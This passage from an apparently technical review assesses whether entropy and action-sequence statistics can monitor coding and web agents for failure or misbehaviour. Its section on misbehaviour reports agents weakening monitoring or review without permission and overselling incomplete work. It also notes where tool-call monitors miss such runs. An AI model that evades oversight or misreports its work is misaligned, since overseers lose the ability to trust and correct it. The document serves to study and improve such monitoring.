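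Only one half stood out on each dataset, though, and the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. With runs divided into thirds, entropy by phase had an AUROC of 0.705 on SWE-agent but 0.349 on the airline tasks, which is far enough below 0.5 to mean that the relationship is reversed there.

Loops are also associated with failure in some settings and success in others. On SWE-agent, failed runs returned to earlier states 2.2 times as often as successful ones. On WebArena, successful runs did so about 1.5 times as often as failed ones, which Cho and colleagues interpret as productive exploration. An alarm for repetitive behaviour could therefore work for a coding agent but mostly flag successful runs of a web agent.

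#### Transition probabilities

Cho and colleagues argue that cross-entropy is close to the best possible signal of failure, because the difference between a run's cross-entropies under a model of success and a model of failure is a likelihood ratio. But on SWE-agent, the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of only 0.626, and cross-entropy did no better than guessing, at 0.452. On SWE-smith, cross-entropy reached 0.719.

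One reason is that successful and failed runs had nearly the same transition probabilities on SWE-agent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over the states, was only 0.001. With a divergence that small, even the best test would have an AUROC of only about 0.6 over 56 steps. Their argument also assumes that the next action depends only on the current state, and the model ignores when a run ends. A few summary statistics of the symbols, including length and the share of repeated states, reached an AUROC of 0.782. Adding a marker for the end of each session would give the likelihood ratio some of the information in these statistics.

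#### Planning and editing

Among the features Deng tested, the share of planning was the strongest predictor of failure in the DunCrew sessions. Its correlation with success was −0.256, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in outcomes. A high share of planning may partly be a consequence of failure, because an agent that plans first and fails before it has executed much will end up with one.

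The second finding is weaker. Sessions containing the sequence plan, explore, plan succeeded 83.3% of the time, 10.4 percentage points lower than the rate for other sessions. This result rests on seven failures in 42 sessions. Deng reports it as the only three-letter pattern significant at the 5% level, but four letters allow 64 such patterns, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

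Deng then applied the coding to 2,000 SWE-agent runs, of which 16.9% solved their task. Planning never occurs in that coding, so the strongest result could not be tested. According to the main comparison, the agent verified its work after 54.2% of edits in successful runs and 28.1% in failed ones. (Deng's discussion of limitations instead gives 28.1% for successful runs and 13.5% for failed ones, without explaining the discrepancy.)

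Counting submission as verification makes the gap look larger. Successful runs contain about seven edits, and failed runs about twelve. If each run submits once, directly after an edit, this rule accounts for about 15 percentage points in successful runs and 8 in failed runs. By this estimate, the rule explains at most 7 of the 26 points in the gap.

Two studies found that long streaks of edits predict failure. In Deng's SWE-agent data, four edits in a row occurred about six times as often per failed run as per successful run, partly because failed runs were almost twice as long. Oderinwale counted streaks of at least five edits. For DeepSeek-V3 in the Moatless harness, 80% of runs with such a streak failed, compared with 59% of the others. For Claude 3.5, the success rate fell from 26% to 11% when a run had such a streak. These streaks are easy to detect without estimating entropy.

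### Alarms during a run

A monitor that could stop a failing run early would save computing time. Cho and colleagues simulated one that uses only the sequence of states. On SWE-agent, it triggered 32% of the way through a run on average, and its F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the test runs failed.

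The reported precision and detection rate imply that the monitor flagged 322 of 337 failed runs and 53 of 63 successful ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Predictions from the first quarter of a run had an AUROC of about 0.66, which is better than guessing but too low for a reliable alarm.

The monitor relies mainly on the cycle rate, which appears to be the share of steps that return to an earlier state. It depends heavily on run length. Stuck runs average a cycle rate of 0.924 over 99 steps, and early exits average 0.755 over 29 steps. Both figures correspond to about seven different states. A run with seven states crosses the monitor's threshold of 0.778 after about 32 steps, so the monitor may work much like a limit on run length.

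Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss most failures. The last column of this table shows what precision would be if only 2% of runs failed:

| Alarm | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 96% | 84% | 0.859 | 0.02 |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 85% | 71% | 0.864 | 0.02 |
| Cycle rate above 0.842 | 65% | 37% | 0.905 | 0.04 |
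| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 39% | 10% | 0.956 | 0.08 |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 11% | 0% | 1.000 | Uncertain |

The strictest threshold produced no false alarms in 63 successful runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.6%. At that rate, if 2% of runs fail, as few as 5% of alarms could be for runs that actually fail.

Deng let a monitor called Governor intervene in live sessions. Governor adds a warning to the model's instructions when it detects a pattern such as twelve exploratory steps in a row. The success rate was 88.1% in the 101 sessions before deployment and 94.3% in the 246 sessions after it. Average token use fell by 44%.

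This is weak evidence that the warnings prevented failures. Deng acknowledges that sessions were not randomly assigned, and the difference in success rates is at the edge of statistical significance. The fall in token use is larger, but users may also have started sending easier tasks.

Deng also notes that, after deployment, sessions with a warning succeeded more often (96.4%) than those without (86.8%). But several warnings can occur only after many steps, and sessions that failed early never got that far. In the DunCrew data, sessions of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, whereas on SWE-agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones. Deng's team had planned to stop long sessions but dropped the rule after seeing this result.

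### Recognising the agent

Action statistics seem better at identifying an agent than at judging its work. Oderinwale trained a classifier on the action patterns of coding agents with different models and harnesses. It identified the correct agent for 85.7% of unseen runs, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the test contained only new tasks, so the classifier had not just memorised which agent did which task.

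Predicting whether a run would succeed was harder. For each Claude 3.5 run, Oderinwale found the most similar other run and predicted the same outcome. The best similarity measure had an F1 score of 0.347, compared with 0.13 to 0.24 for choosing a run at random. These patterns could therefore be more useful to an operator for detecting that a provider has replaced a model than for detecting that a task is going wrong.

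Oderinwale also tested how well an agent's next action can be predicted. For Claude 3.5 in the fixed Agentless harness, predictions were correct 82% of the time, against a baseline of 31%. For the same model in the SWE-agent harness, where the model chooses its own steps, they were correct 50% of the time, against a baseline of 18%. If 50% is the best accuracy possible from the same history, at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains about the next action.

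Accuracy can also underestimate how regular an agent is. Every Agentless run in this study followed the same 13 steps, so a predictor that tracked its position in the sequence would always be right. Accuracy was probably only 82% because the predictor had too little memory, just as short blocks make a fixed loop look random.

Oderinwale's entropies show no consistent relationship with success across harnesses. They use the learned vocabulary described earlier, in which one symbol can stand for several actions:

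| Harness | Model | Entropy in bits | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 5.76 | 19.8% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3 Opus | 5.58 | 11.7% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 | 5.56 | 23.9% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 5.47 | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 | 5.26 | 59.0% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 | 5.14 | 50.7% |
| DARS | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.44 | 47.0% |
| Moatless | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.71 | 30.7% |
| Agentless | Claude 3.5 | 0.00 | 40.7% |

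Within the SWE-agent harness, the two most successful models have the lowest entropies. They are also the newest of the six, so their lower entropy may be unrelated to their success. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the pattern may not hold for agents deployed today.

In Arigbabu's synthetic data, the agent with the highest entropy was the most successful, but it succeeded in 14 of its 18 runs and the next agent in 13. The test had 72 runs in total, with four agents attempting six tasks three times each. The second part of the study used only six runs of the course-planning agent described earlier.

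Arigbabu concludes that entropy helps to locate where behaviour changed but does not show whether the change is good or bad. The conflicting results above support the second claim well. The first is plausible but untested, because neither set of runs included a change in an agent's behaviour. A test would have to alter an agent at a known point and check whether the entropy readings changed there.

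### Whether a Markov model fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* models an agent's run as a Markov chain that ends in either success or failure. The chain then gives the probability of success within any number of steps. In the simplest case, suppose that at every step an agent has a 6% chance of finishing successfully and a 4% chance of failing for good. It eventually succeeds 60% of the time, but its chance of succeeding within ten steps is

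0.6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 0.39.

The study fitted Markov chains to seven sets of 200 runs and tested them on 200 further runs from each set. The predicted and observed success curves differed by at most 0.053, and with 200 test runs, sampling error alone could explain much of that gap. The runs were synthetic and generated by Markov chains, so the result shows that the fitting procedure works but does not show that agents behave like Markov chains, a limit the study acknowledges.

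Its most useful result for monitoring is that a model can reproduce an overall statistic well while getting the agent's memory wrong. The researchers generated 15 sets of runs in which each step depended on the previous two, then fitted a model that uses only the previous one. A test based on how long successful runs took never detected the error, while the Akaike information criterion, which works much like the Bayesian criterion described earlier, detected it every time.

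Real traces would probably fail the same check. In the SWE-agent data, conditioning on the previous two symbols instead of one lowers the entropy by 0.26 bits per symbol. Over the roughly 111,000 symbols in the 2,000 runs, this saves about 29,000 bits, which exceeds the penalty of about 18,000 bits for the extra parameters. Much of the additional memory comes from the alternation of user messages and actions, so an operator who removed the user messages would need to repeat the check.

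Deng's transition table suggests that steps in a log without such alternation can depend much less on the step before. Knowing the previous letter lowers the uncertainty about the next from 1.58 to about 1.38 bits, or 13%, compared with 51 to 68% in Cho and colleagues' traces. But coding the log with only four letters may hide dependence between individual tools.

### Misbehaviour in coding agents

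Agents usually fail tasks through honest mistakes rather than misbehaviour. The most direct claim about detecting misbehaviour comes from Datadog's summary of a conference talk, which describes 656 runs of Claude Sonnet, Opus and Haiku. Datadog's monitor compares the number, order and variety of an agent's tool calls with a baseline of clean runs. Every alarm was correct on well-defined tasks (100% precision), but the method did not work on vague ones. About 30% of the misaligned runs had normal-looking tool calls and were detected only by comparing outputs.

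The pattern is plausible because clean runs of a well-defined task resemble each other, so an unusual run stands out. Clean runs of a vague task differ so much that a misaligned run may not stand out. The summary also fits the earlier point that an agent can use the same sequence of tools to do something different.

The 100% figure is hard to assess because the summary does not give the number of alarms, the number of clean runs or the share of misaligned runs that the monitor caught. If the monitor raised no false alarms in 300 clean runs, for example, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%. At that rate, if 2% of sessions were misaligned and the monitor caught 70% of them, its precision would be about 59%.

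As of December 2026, Datadog does not appear to have published a fuller account. The company sells monitoring software, and according to TechTarget's *DASH 2026* (2026), its new products include a preview of AI Guard, which blocks malicious instructions to coding agents. Datadog therefore has a commercial interest in showing that such monitoring works, although the summary describes where the method fails.

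A rate of 2% is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 transcripts from the public dataset SWE-chat and from internal use of coding agents. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In 1.8%, it seriously oversold its work, for example by declaring an incomplete task finished.

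Weakening a review process may require unusual actions, such as editing a configuration file, but a coarse alphabet would record this like any other edit. Overselling happens in the agent's messages, so a string of tool calls can at most show a related sign, such as no test run before the agent announces success.

### What a direct test would need

To test the complexity-entropy plane directly, researchers could make known changes to an agent and check whether its point on the plane moves as predicted. The changes should include harmful ones, such as a fault that traps the agent in a loop or an instruction to skip tests, and harmless ones, such as a new tool or a different mix of tasks. The test should also include sham updates, to measure how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

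The researchers should write down their predictions in advance. A loop should lower h, and random tool choices should raise it. Swapping two actions should leave h, E and C unchanged. Without these predictions, almost any change in the measures could be taken as evidence that they work, since the same change can accompany failure in one kind of task and success in another.

The old and new versions of the agent should receive the same tasks, or random halves of the same stream of tasks, with the same tools and files. Once this comparison works, the researchers could let the mix of tasks vary as it would in real use and count the false alarms that result.

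They would also need much more data than most of these studies had. At 56 symbols per run, a window of 10,000 symbols takes about 180 runs, so the whole SWE-agent collection would fill only 11 windows. Measuring a false-alarm rate of around 1% would take at least 200 windows in which the agent had not changed, or about 36,000 runs. An entropy-rate monitor could use shorter windows, but reconstructing causal states from less data would make estimates of statistical complexity unreliable.

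Natural cases of misbehaviour are even harder to collect. At the 1.9% rate found in SWE-chat, finding 100 sessions with severe weakening of oversight would require labelling about 5,300 sessions. Researchers can produce cases faster with adversarial prompts, but Datadog reports that only prompts based on rewards reliably caused misalignment in its runs. A test that relied on those prompts might cover just one kind of misbehaviour.

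The plane should then be compared, at the same false-alarm rate, with simpler monitors, including run length, the frequency of each action, and cross-entropy under a model of the old behaviour. All the monitors should use the same symbols and baseline sessions. The results should include the delay before each alarm and the precision expected at realistic failure rates.

To find out whether C is worth estimating, the researchers could train one detector on the simpler measures and another on the same measures plus h, E and C. If the second detector is no better on unseen agents and harnesses, the operator can leave out the causal states. The researchers could try a first version of this comparison for failed tasks with little effort, using Cho and colleagues' traces, which already have outcome labels. They would need to estimate h, E and C from groups of runs with similar outcomes, because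 single runs are too short, and then test whether these estimates distinguish the groups better than action frequencies do.
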